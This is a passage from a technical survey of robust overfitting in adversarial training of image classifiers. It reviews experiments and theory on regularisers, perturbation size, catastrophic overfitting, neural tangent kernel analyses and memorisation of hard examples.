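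A regulariser built for robustness, such as TRADES, does not always prevent the decline. Rice and colleagues ran TRADES with two network sizes and two schedules, and robustness fell in three of the four combinations. The exception was the smaller network on the short schedule. They attribute this to the network's limited capacity and to the schedule ending before training had converged.

### Wider networks

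In linear models, having many more parameters than examples makes long training safer. Rice and colleagues tested whether size also protects adversarially trained networks. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. These networks have a width factor that multiplies the number of channels in each layer, so doubling it roughly quadruples the number of weights.

| Width factor | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise |
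|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 41.8 | 48.8 | 7.0 |

The wider network was more robust at its best and at the end of training, but its robustness still fell 7 points between the two. Its final error was well above the narrower network's best error, so stopping at the right time helped more than the extra weights did. Robustness clearly declined at every width tested.

As width increased, the final robust error rose and then fell, as in double descent, and it kept falling beyond a factor of about 5. Widening a network and training it for longer both allow a closer fit to the training images, but here widening improved robustness while longer training reduced it. Rice and colleagues conclude that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena. Robust error rose slightly less during longer training at factor 20, so much wider networks might lose less robustness,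 but 20 was the largest factor their hardware could handle.

### Penalties and data augmentation against early stopping

The most direct evidence against the claim about regularisation comes from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues tried four common regularisers at several strengths each, training for the full 200 epochs. An L1 penalty penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero, while an L2 penalty is weight decay. The other two are forms of data augmentation. Cutout masks a patch of each image, and mixup blends pairs of images, with a parameter α that sets how even the blends tend to be.

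| Method | Best setting | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on a validation set | none | 46.7 | 46.9 | 0.2 |
| L1 penalty | 0.00005 | 48.6 | 53.0 | 4.4 |
| L2 penalty | 0.005 or 0.05 | 46.4 | 55.2 | 8.8 |
| Cutout | 14-pixel patch | 46.7 | 48.8 | 2.1 |
| Mixup | α = 1.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 | 2.8 |

For early stopping, "final" means the checkpoint that the validation set selected. None of the four regularisers matched early stopping at the end of training. They also did little to improve the best checkpoint: the lowest error in the table, 46.3%, is only 0.4 points below the best with early stopping alone. Only adding 500,000 unlabelled images clearly improved the results, and that changes the amount of data as well as the regularisation.

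The L2 row matters most for the theory, but it contains errors. The published table repeats the final error, 55.2, as the rise, although 55.2 minus 46.4 is 8.8. An appendix table in the preprint lists the rise as 8.8 but the final error as 51.4%, which is inconsistent. The best penalty strength is 0.005 in a figure caption but 0.05 in the text. With either final error, the L2 penalty did clearly worse than early stopping.

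Weak L1 and L2 penalties did not prevent the decline. Strong ones did, but only by preventing the network from learning much, so training and test error became equally high. A penalty of 100 had the same effect in the ridge example, where 0.09 was a reasonable compromise. Rice and colleagues found no such value for L1 or L2.

Their search was coarse, however. They tried four strengths of L1, each ten times the last, and six of L2, most also a factor of ten apart. The shift from robust overfitting to learning too little happened between neighbouring values, so the search could have missed a better value between them. They also kept the learning rate and its schedule fixed, although the best rate can depend on the penalty.

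L2 regularisation in this network also differs from ridge regression in a more basic way, because ResNet-18 has normalisation layers and the penalty therefore acts mainly through the effective learning rate. The failure of the L2 penalty is thus weaker evidence against the linear theory than it first seems, but it does show that the theory's remedy does not simply carry over to such a network.

Rice and colleagues tried Cutout with patches from 2 to 20 pixels wide. Robustness still fell steadily at every patch size, though it fell less with larger patches.

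Mixup did better than its 2.8-point rise in robust error suggests. Robust error fluctuated widely, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points over the last five epochs, so part of the rise comes from comparing a lucky checkpoint with an average. Apart from this noise, Rice and colleagues saw robust test error fall during training, and they conclude that mixup prevents robust overfitting to some degree. But the final model's robust error was 2.2 points higher than the early-stopped model's, and its clean error was also higher, at 23.3% compared with 18.2%. Mixup came close to removing the drop in robustness, but adequate regularisation also has to end as well as early stopping, and mixup did not.

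These experiments rule out the claim that any standard regulariser, properly tuned, makes long adversarial training harmless, but some form of regularisation still might. Rice and colleagues tested one addition at a time, on one small network and one dataset, and did not try weight averaging or combinations such as cutout with a stronger penalty. One later method uses a second network's predictions as softer training labels. Chen, Zhang and colleagues proposed it in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (2020), a few months after Rice and colleagues' study appeared.

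The claim that long training does no harm with the right regulariser needs actual cases in which long training ends as well as early stopping. If every failure could be blamed on not having found the right regulariser yet, no experiment could count against the claim. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports one possible case, in which robust overfitting disappeared in experiments where the attack and the network optimised different objectives. It also notes that none of the earlier explanations it cites traces robust overfitting to a fundamental limit of adversarial training. However, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure mode and describes early stopping and weight averaging as only partial remedies.

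### The size of the perturbation

The decline also depends on epsilon, the largest change the attack may make. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with almost the same recipe as Rice and colleagues, using L-infinity attacks with epsilon set to 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. At 2/255, robust test accuracy fell only slightly after its peak, and the fall grew with epsilon.

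This makes robust overfitting look less like a special property of adversarial training. Adversarial training with an epsilon of zero is the same as ordinary training, where a decline is rare, and the harm grows gradually as epsilon increases. All of these runs used a weight decay of 0.0005, which is therefore nearly enough regularisation for small perturbations but too little for larger ones.

Above 8/255, the pattern seems to reverse. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent from the same study.

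| Epsilon | Best | Last | Drop in points | Drop as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 10% |

The last column shows that the networks lost about the same share of their best accuracy each time, so the drops at large epsilon could be smaller mostly because these networks had less robustness to lose. Wei and colleagues instead take the smaller drops as a sign that very large perturbations weaken robust overfitting. They argue that when epsilon is large, there are fewer features that the network learns early and later abandons.

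### Sudden collapse under single-step attacks

Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of nearly all robustness, mainly affects fast adversarial training. This kind of training saves computation by using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single large step.

Rice and colleagues observed both catastrophic and robust overfitting with this method. With the recommended step size of 10/255, long training on CIFAR-10 eventually led to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse. A step size of 7/255 prevented the collapse but not the more gradual robust overfitting, and robust error still rose from 53.7% at the best checkpoint to 59.8% after 200 epochs.

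Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the collapse at a large epsilon of 16/255 in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. Their ResNet-18 collapsed in the 13th epoch. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, at the most robust checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Test images | Best checkpoint | Final model |
|---|---|---|
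| Clean | 54.7 | 80.8 |
| Perturbed by FGSM | 34.3 | 76.6 |
| Perturbed by ten-step PGD | 26.0 | 0.0 |

By the two upper rows, training was a success. Only the stronger attack revealed that the network had no real robustness left.

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants in a network by adding a trigger pattern to some training images. They propose that single-step perturbations come to contain a pattern that reveals the correct class, and that the network learns to recognise this pattern, which is easier than learning to resist perturbations in general. They also found that a few weights in the collapsed networks had become far larger than the other weights in their layer.

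They then tested whether regularisation could prevent this. With a plain L2 penalty, the networks still lost their robustness late in training, averaged over three runs. Clipping the largest weights helped in part but left training unstable. A penalty aimed at outlying weights worked. It multiplies each weight's distance from the layer's average size by a factor that grows exponentially with that distance. The factor is 1 when the distance is ten times the average, but only about 0.007 when it is five times, so ordinary weights are almost unaffected. With this penalty, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 36.8% at the best checkpoint and 36.2% at the end, and all three runs stayed stable.

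The outcome here depended on the form of the penalty, which supports the earlier point that one regulariser's failure is weak evidence about others. But the result does not apply directly to robust overfitting. Training with a multi-step attack usually avoids the collapse without any new penalty, but Rice and colleagues still saw the gradual decline when they trained with ten-step PGD.

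## Are adversarial perturbations not already a form of regularisation?

Adversarial training changes the loss, and in a linear model the change works much like a penalty on the weights. Every adversarially trained network already has some of the regularisation it needs, but in classification this built-in penalty weakens as the classifier becomes more confident. Once the classifier can fit the whole perturbed training set, the penalty no longer limits the size of the weights.

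### How an attack becomes a penalty

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, computes the score $w^\top x+b$ and picks the class that matches its sign. The margin of an example is $m=y\,(w^\top x+b)$, which is positive when the classifier is right and increases with its confidence in the correct class. The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, is the two-class form of the cross-entropy loss.

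An L-infinity attack may move each input value by up to $\epsilon$. Moving the $j$-th value by $\delta_j$ changes the margin by $y\,w_j\delta_j$, so the most the attack can take away through that value is $\epsilon|w_j|$. It can do this to every value at once, and the reductions add up:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;y\,\big(w^\top(x+\delta)+b\big)=m-\epsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the L1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. An L2 attack instead lowers the margin by $\epsilon$ times their L2 norm. In general, an attack limited to size $\epsilon$ in some norm lowers the margin by $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the weights.

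In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived the L1 term for logistic regression and showed how large it can be with many inputs. Their classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under an attack with $\epsilon$ = 0.25, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

The table shows two examples with $\epsilon$ = 0.5, first with the original weights and then with all weights (and $b$) multiplied by 5. The last column gives the strength of the built-in penalty, which is the rate at which the loss rises with the L1 norm if the clean margin stays fixed.

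| Example | Clean margin | L1 norm | Robust margin | Logistic loss | Penalty strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.060 |
| A, weights × 5 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| B, weights × 5 | 4 | 10 | −1 | 1.31 | 0.37 |

In example A, larger weights increase the clean margin by more than the attack takes away. The loss falls almost to zero, and nothing limits the growth of the weights. In example B, the attack takes away more than larger weights add, so larger weights increase the loss.

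### When the penalty stops acting

The example's distance from the decision boundary, measured by the largest change to any input value, is its clean margin divided by the L1 norm of the weights. This distance is 1.5 for A and 0.4 for B, and scaling the weights does not change it. Increasing their scale lowers the adversarial loss whenever the distance exceeds $\epsilon$.

An ordinary L1 penalty has a fixed strength $\lambda$. The strength of the penalty built into adversarial training is $\epsilon$ times the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class on the perturbed example, so it fades as the fit improves. Goodfellow and colleagues noted this difference and added that adversarial training makes underfitting worse. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) points out that with a medium $\epsilon$ such as 0.25, logistic regression fits poorly for much of its training.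 During that time, the L1 term acts like an ordinary penalty added to the loss.

For a whole training set, the outcome depends on whether any single set of weights can keep every example further than $\epsilon$ from the boundary. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that there is a sharp threshold for a loss that behaves like the logistic loss on confident predictions. The threshold is the largest distance from the boundary that a linear classifier can guarantee for every training example. If $\epsilon$ is above it, adversarial training has a single finite solution, which clean training would also reach with a norm penalty of some strength. If $\epsilon$ is below it, the loss can approach zero but never reach it, and the weights grow forever.

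Scaling up all the weights by the same factor doesn't change any decision, so their growth is not harmful in itself. But as the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the loss, and these may be the atypical or mislabelled ones. The direction of the weights then depends on a small part of the training set.

The perturbations can still influence that final direction. Li and colleagues show that training with L-infinity attacks below the threshold converges to the classifier with the widest L2 margin on the perturbed examples, which generally differs from the result of clean training. Training with L2 attacks converges to the same direction as clean training, only faster, so the penalty has no lasting effect on the classifier's decisions.

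Perturbed examples are easier to separate when there are many features. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) trained logistic classifiers against L-infinity attacks with 1,000 examples, 8,000 features and no wrong labels. The classifiers could fit the perturbed training set, and the perturbations' built-in penalty did not stop them overfitting. At convergence, they were less robust on new data than with early stopping or an added ridge penalty.

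A deep network's margin has no such simple formula, but the network may avoid the penalty more easily than a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can keep its output constant around each training point and still give different points different outputs. In principle, it can therefore resist perturbations of the training images but not of new ones.

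Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits show that adversarial training regularises a deep network, but only to a limited extent. A large network had a test error of 1.14% on clean images without adversarial training and 0.78% with it. An L1 penalty on the first layer was no substitute. At a strength of 0.0025, the network had over 5% error on its own training set, and weaker penalties did not help. But even with adversarial training and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the researchers stopped early. They used the adversarial validation error to choose the number of epochs because the clean validation error had become flat while the adversarial error had not.

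### Squared loss keeps the penalty

A regression model has to predict a particular number, so it cannot escape the attack by becoming more confident. The attack moves the prediction away from the target by up to $\epsilon$ times the dual norm, whichever side of the target the prediction is on. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, write the worst-case squared error of one example as

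$$\big(\,|y-w^\top x|+\epsilon\,\|w\|_*\,\big)^2$$

where $\|w\|_*$ is the L1 norm for L-infinity attacks and the L2 norm for L2 attacks. Even if the model fits the clean example perfectly, the loss is $\epsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$. The only way to bring it to zero is to make all the weights zero, so the penalty never switches off. Donhauser and colleagues draw the same contrast: linear classifiers can often fit a perturbed training set, but regression models normally cannot.

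Adversarial training often gives solutions similar to those of ordinary penalties. In data on 442 diabetes patients, with ten measurements each, Ribeiro and colleagues found that L-infinity adversarial training gave almost the same coefficients as lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty), and that L2 adversarial training closely resembled ridge regression.

The built-in penalty also adjusts to the noise level. Expanding the square gives a term equal to $2\epsilon$ times the size of the error times the norm of the weights, so larger errors increase the penalty on large weights. The right strength for ridge or lasso depends on the noise level, but for L-infinity attacks Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound with a recommended radius that is independent of the noise level.

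A penalty that is always active can still fail to prevent overfitting. Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and its only training example has an input of 1 and a target of 1. Its adversarial loss is $(|1-w|+\epsilon|w|)^2$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, this loss is smallest at $w = 1$, so the model fits the clean target exactly. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 0.25$ would give $w = 0.8$. When $\epsilon$ exceeds 1, the best weight for the adversarial loss jumps to zero.

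The difference comes from the shape of the loss near a perfect fit. The squared error in ridge regression is almost flat there, so even a weak penalty can move the weight. The adversarial loss has a kink at the perfect fit, so a weak penalty cannot move the weight. Ribeiro and colleagues prove more generally that, when a model has more weights than examples, adversarial training up to a threshold radius gives the solution that fits every clean example exactly and has the smallest dual norm. For L2 attacks, unpenalised gradient descent starting from zero reaches the same solution, so L2 adversarial training below the threshold fits noise in the targets as completely as ordinary training does.

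In all the examples, the threshold rose relative to the typical size of the inputs as the number of features grew. A perturbation that regularises a small model well may therefore not prevent exact fitting in a large one. When the aim is robustness, the radius depends on the attack that the model has to resist, and it need not suit the noise in the data. In an experiment on predicting a trait of wheat from 1,000 genetic features, adversarial training with the best radius did much better than an exact fit, but the results became similar as the number of features grew.

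Linear adversarial training is a convex problem, so a suitable solver reaches the minimum from any starting point. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) solves the regression version with a series of ridge regressions. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to kernel methods, which fit a linear model to a very large, possibly infinite, set of features computed from the input. The extended method perturbs these features instead of the input. The resulting loss is again the squared sum of the error and a norm penalty, and for a suitably matched radius it is an upper bound on the loss under input perturbations.

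They tested the method on Abalone, a standard regression dataset. The scores below are R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The attack could change each input value by 0.1.

| Training method | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, tuned on clean data | 0.57 | −0.16 |
| Feature perturbations, radius 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Feature perturbations, radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

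The larger radius made the model more robust but much less accurate on clean data, so a perturbation, like a ridge penalty, can be too strong.

### Why the effect can fade in very wide networks

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, give a different reason why the regularising effect might disappear. They study networks whose layers become infinitely wide. The weights hardly change during training, so the network's output is almost a linear function of them. Training can then be described by a matrix $K$, the neural tangent kernel, whose entries measure how much a training step on one example changes the output for another.

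With squared loss, Fu and Wang derive an exact formula for the output on a new input $x$ after training for time $t$:

$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+k(x)^\top K^{-1}\Big(I-e^{-K\,\Xi(t)}\Big)\,(y-f_0)$$

Here $f_0(x)$ is the output for $x$ before training, $f_0$ is the list of outputs for the training examples at that point, and $y$ is the list of targets. The vector $k(x)$ describes how steps on the training examples affect the output for $x$. The perturbations enter only through the diagonal matrix $\Xi(t)$, which has one entry per training example:

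$$\Xi_{ii}(t)=\int_0^t e^{a_i(\tau)}\,d\tau$$

The exponent $a_i$ is larger if the attack on example $i$ is stronger or if the network's output is more sensitive to its input. Without an attack, $a_i$ is zero and every entry equals $t$, which gives the formula for ordinary training. With an attack, each example has its own effective training time, which grows faster the more the attack increases that example's error.

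Suppose two examples do not affect each other, $K$ is 1 for both, and their clocks run at rates 1 and 3. At time 0.5, the network has fitted the first by 39% and the second by 78%, so the perturbations have changed the model. At time 5, it has fitted both by more than 99%. Over time, the exponential term goes to zero and $\Xi(t)$ drops out of the formula. The network then converges to the same result as ordinary training, and Fu and Wang propose this degeneration as the main cause of robust overfitting.

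*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies ordinary training of very wide networks on noisy regression data. It proves that the error under attack diverges if the network goes on to fit the data exactly, whereas early stopping achieves the best possible rate of learning. It also proves that, for an existing estimator that can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well on clean inputs, the error under attack becomes infinite after a finite training time.

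### The Adv-NTK experiment

If the robustness comes from $\Xi(t)$, we should be able to choose the matrix's entries directly instead of letting them grow. Fu and Wang's method, Adv-NTK, builds an infinitely wide network from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and adjusts the matrix to lower the loss on another 2,000 images under PGD attack. In effect, it picks a separate stopping time for each training image and class.

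The table compares it with an infinitely wide network after unlimited ordinary training, and with finite networks at the end of standard adversarial training. All are plain fully connected networks. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent at $\epsilon$ = 4/255.

| Layers | Infinite width, ordinary training | Finite width, adversarial training | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.9 | 30.6 | 27.4 |
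| 5 | 16.2 | 28.7 | 29.0 |
| 10 | 24.4 | 10.0 | 30.9 |

With five layers, Adv-NTK improved on ordinary training by almost 13 points and matched adversarial training. The difference of 0.3 points between the last two columns is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The ten-layer finite network failed to learn and did no better than guessing.

These results support the view that finite values of $\Xi$ can make a wide network more robust. They don't show that a fading effect of $\Xi$ causes the loss of robustness in real adversarial training. Fu and Wang did not compare Adv-NTK with an ordinarily trained wide network stopped at one well-chosen time. Given the result of Hou and colleagues, some of the improvement may come from not fitting the data completely. Adv-NTK also did not beat the best checkpoint of the finite networks, which Fu and Wang attribute to non-linear behaviour that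 the theory leaves out.

### How far the theory applies to real training

Fu and Wang's most questionable assumption is that the attack follows the gradient of the loss for a fixed time. With squared loss, this gradient is proportional to the error, so the attack multiplies the error by some factor. PGD can use the full radius however small the loss is, and on a linear model an attack of fixed radius adds to the error rather than multiplying it. The table compares an attack that triples the error with one that adds 1 to it.

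| Error on the clean example | Error tripled | Error plus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

An attack of the first kind vanishes as the fit becomes perfect, so, unsurprisingly, its effect on training vanishes too. Fu and Wang allow the attack's strength to change over time, but for the attack to keep adding 1 to the error, its strength would have to grow without limit as the clean error approached zero.

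Their linear approximation also calculates each weight update from the features of the clean image, while real adversarial training uses those of the perturbed image. In linear regression, this shift in the features pulls the weights towards zero, so the approximation leaves out the part of adversarial training that most resembles a penalty.

The theory has no weight decay either. In the one-direction ridge example, an attack that multiplies the error by $q$ changes the equation to $dw/dt=qs(b-w)-\lambda w$. Without a penalty, $w$ still ends at $b$ whatever the value of $q$. Adding the penalty moves the endpoint to $qsb/(qs+\lambda)$, so both the penalty and the attack affect the result however long training lasts. Degeneration is therefore not inevitable, although the result is not guaranteed to be robust.

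The assumption of squared loss is also restrictive, because most image classifiers use cross-entropy. If such a classifier can separate its perturbed training set, no finite weights minimise the loss. In the linear case, the weights are certain to converge to the same direction as in ordinary training only if the attacks are L2.

Fu and Wang limit the result to small perturbations. With large ones, some of the clocks may run so much faster than others that part of the exponential term never disappears, and the network then ends in a different state. This restriction fits poorly with the experiments of Wei and colleagues, in which the decline was smallest for small perturbations.

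Infinite width is also a poor model of some real networks. A finite network with five convolutional layers reached 54.5% robust accuracy on SVHN at 4/255, compared with 32.7% for Adv-NTK. Its accuracy was still rising when training ended, which Fu and Wang attribute to the run being too short. They did see robust overfitting in some finite-network runs, but those used fixed-radius PGD and a weight decay of 0.0005, so they did not meet the theory's conditions.

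The observed decline is also far from full degeneration. The CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues still had a robust accuracy of 48.6% after 200 epochs, far more than ordinary training provides. The formula describes a limit but not how quickly a real network should approach it, so much longer training might bring the network closer. But that run used weight decay and a fixed-radius attack, which are absent from the theory and could keep the network from ever reaching the limit.

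## Why does robustness on new images fall while training continues?

The decline usually begins soon after the learning rate drops, when the network starts to fit its perturbed training images much more closely. Researchers have attributed it to a shortage of data and, in very wide networks, to the fading effect of perturbations. They have also proposed several explanations of what the network learns at that stage and why this reduces robustness on new images. The best choice of regulariser depends on which of these explanations is right.

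### Memorising hard examples

Large networks can memorise a training set even when its labels are random. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested whether they can also do this under attack, by training a Wide ResNet against ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The network reached almost 100% robust accuracy on these training images with TRADES, but failed to learn them at all with plain PGD training, although the same architecture clearly had the capacity.

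Dong and colleagues trace plain PGD training's failure to memorise random labels to unstable gradients. A small change to the weights also changes the perturbations, so the gradient can jump from one step to the next. TRADES avoids the problem because its loss on clean images dominates at first, so the network memorises those before the perturbed ones. Plain PGD training also memorised the random labels when the researchers started it on clean images and gradually increased the contribution of perturbed ones to the loss. The usual regularisers, such as data augmentation, weight decay and dropout, made little difference to how well TRADES memorised the labels.

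True labels set a target of 100% probability for one class. Some photographs lie close to the boundary between two classes, and a perturbation can move them to a point where a sensible classifier would split the probability between the two. The 100% target is then wrong, and Dong and colleagues argue that it acts like a noisy label. The network fits the easy images first and memorises the ambiguous ones after the learning rate drops, which distorts its decisions on new images.

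In support, they report that robustness does not fall when epsilon is small, and that the same images are hard for two independently trained networks. The rank correlation between the networks' losses was 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty. Difficulty therefore depends largely on the images, but this does not prove that fitting the hard ones causes the decline.

*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) comes closer to a direct test, with 200-epoch runs on the easiest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the hardest 10,000 or a random 10,000. With PGD training, robust test accuracy did not fall when the model trained on the easiest images, but it fell with the random ones and fell most with the hardest. Ordinary training on the same subsets produced no severe decline. For the full training set, *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial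 Robustness* (2026) reports that accuracy on the easy training images stays the same after the learning rate drops, so test performance falls while the model is fitting the hard ones.

A theoretical result shows what fitting noise costs, though only for squared loss. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, consider a model whose average error on clean training data, $R$, is below the variance of the noise in the targets, $\sigma^2$. Such a model must have fitted some of the noise. If $L$ is the steepest slope of its output and $\rho$ the size of the perturbation, its error under attack is higher on new data than on the training data by at least

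$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\rho\big)^2$$

With a noise variance of 0.25, a training error of 0.09 and $L\rho=0.1$, the gap is at least 0.09. The bound does not constrain a steep enough model, but only because the attack may then do as much damage on the training data as on new data. The result concerns the generalisation gap of a finished model and does not involve training time, so it cannot explain why robustness falls from the best checkpoint to the last.

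If memorised labels cause the drop, training on less certain targets should reduce it. Dong and colleagues used temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises departures from it. Training then pushes the network less strongly towards full confidence on images it has long been unsure about. This reduced the best-to-last drop under AutoAttack from 5.9 points to 1.0. Label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to all the others equally, reduced it only to 4.6. Apparently the targets have to reflect which images are ambiguous, rather than being softened equally for every image.

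### A model that learns faster than the attack can respond

In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) treat adversarial training as a game between the attack and the optimiser that trains the model. At a high learning rate the two are in balance, and robustness stays roughly constant. A lower rate lets the model fit finer detail while the attack stays the same. When they lowered the rate at different epochs, robustness on new images fell after the cut each time. Without a cut, it had not fallen by the end of the run. Larger cuts led to larger declines.

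Their explanation relies on non-robust features, patterns that help to predict the class but that a permitted perturbation can reverse. Suppose that, before the learning rate cut, the network mistakes a perturbed training picture of a ship for an aeroplane because the perturbation has added a faint pattern typical of aeroplanes. After the cut, the network can memorise that this picture is a ship despite the pattern, and so wrongly learns to associate the pattern with ships. A new picture of an aeroplane is then easier to attack, because strengthening an aeroplane pattern can push the answer towards "ship".

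Wang and colleagues checked the first step by collecting perturbed training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and testing checkpoints from epoch 150 onwards on them. The later checkpoints classified most of these images correctly if the learning rate had been cut, but fewer than 25% if it had not.

If the next step is right, a network that often mistook ships for aeroplanes in training before the cut should more often mistake aeroplanes for ships on test images afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that this correlation across pairs of classes rose steadily after the cut and stayed near zero without one. The confusion matrix, a table of how often images of each class receive each label, also became more symmetric. This supports their account, but the symmetry could have a simpler cause. If late errors mostly occur between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, they may increase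 in both directions without any false association.

If the game explains the decline, restraining the model or strengthening the attack after the learning rate is cut should reduce it, and both did. A weight-averaged model's robustness declined only slightly when the learning rate was cut by just half. Raising epsilon after the cut from 8/255 to as much as 16/255, with the test attack still at 8/255, also reduced the decline, though robustness was somewhat lower at the largest value. These experiments are stronger evidence than the confusion matrices because they change the supposed cause directly.

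If the theory is right, a learning rate that is low from the start should have the same effect as cutting the rate during training. It did in the SVHN runs of Rice and colleagues.

### Losing features that classes share

Wei and colleagues look at features that belong to more than one class, such as wheels, which distinguish cars and trucks from animals but not from each other. Early in training, recognising wheels lowers the loss on cars. Later, when the loss is already small, wheels keep it from falling further because they also raise the score for "truck". The network can lower its training loss by relying less on wheels and more on features specific to cars, such as the shape of the roof. It then has less evidence for classifying a new image under attack.

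To measure this, Wei and colleagues used perturbed test images to calculate how much each feature in the network's last layer contributes to each class's score. Classes that rely on the same features have similar lists of contributions. The researchers added up the positive similarities over all pairs of different classes, for a maximum of 90 on CIFAR-10.

| Epsilon in training | Epoch 10 | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
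|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

The score rises and falls with robust accuracy, and it falls less when epsilon is larger. Under knowledge distillation, which uses a second network's predictions as softer labels, robust accuracy declines only a little and the score does not fall much either.

All this evidence is correlational. As a network grows more confident, it separates its classes more sharply, and that alone might lower the score. Ordinary training produces much lower scores than adversarial training without any decline in clean accuracy, so a low score does not by itself show that a network is overfitting.

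Wei and colleagues also analyse a linear model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Where a feature is present, its value has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The loss depends on the strongest rival class, and each shared feature helps only against the rival that lacks it, so the weaker of a class's two shared features decides the outcome. With a ridge penalty, the best weights for a class's own feature and for the shared ones are proportional to

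$$w_{\text{own}}\propto\mu-2\epsilon,\qquad w_{\text{shared}}\propto\max\Big(0,\;\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}-2\epsilon\Big)$$

As epsilon grows, the weight on the shared features reaches zero first. Wei and colleagues then prove that giving these features some weight always makes the correct class more likely to outscore any one other class under attack.

However, a correct classification requires the true class to beat both rivals at once, and shared features do not always help with that. With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, giving the shared features the same weight as the class's own feature raises the chance of a correct answer under attack from 88% to 92% at $\epsilon=0.2$. At $\epsilon=0.4$, where training would discard the shared features, the same weighting lowers the chance from 66% to 57%. The model also compares finished classifiers rather than successive checkpoints, so it doesn't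 show that losing shared features causes robustness to fall during training.

On this account, good labels should preserve similarities between classes, as a second network's predictions do. In the three-class model, even uniform label smoothing keeps shared features in use at larger epsilons, but all the classes there are equally similar. In photographs, some classes are more alike than others, which may be why label smoothing helped so little in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

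### Features that are robust only on the training images

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, attribute the fall to what they call non-effective features, which withstand attack on the training images but not on new ones. The network learns more of these features as the gap between its fit to the training set and its fit to the test set widens. This explanation nearly restates that the network overfits, but their experiments add something to it.

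At epoch 100, just before the decline, Yu and colleagues selected the training images with an adversarial loss below 1.5, meaning the network gave the correct class a probability of at least 22%. Removing these images greatly reduced the decline. The decline was not much smaller when they kept the images but stopped perturbing them. They conclude that the ordinary content of the images, not the perturbations, causes the decline. But leaving many images unperturbed also means training less for robustness, which may be why robustness fell in that run.

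Another experiment varied the size of the perturbations on the low-loss images alone. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack, always with a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Epsilon on low-loss images | Best | Last | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.2 | 36.6 | 8.6 |
| 8/255 | 47.7 | 41.4 | 6.3 |
| 12/255 | 48.6 | 45.4 | 3.2 |
| 16/255 | 49.1 | 46.2 | 2.9 |
| 20/255 | 48.2 | 45.5 | 2.7 |

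Stronger perturbations reduce the drop. The best robustness also improves up to a perturbation strength of 16/255 and then gets worse. Applying extra data augmentation to the low-loss images had a similar effect. A regulariser based on this idea would make training images harder once the network fits them well.

Yu and colleagues note that two earlier methods treat low-loss images in opposite ways. One gives them less weight in training, while the other raises their loss so that they influence training more. Both methods reduce the decline in robustness, and the theory of non-effective features can explain both results. This is also a weakness of the theory, because it is hard to say what result would count against it.

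### Rising curvature

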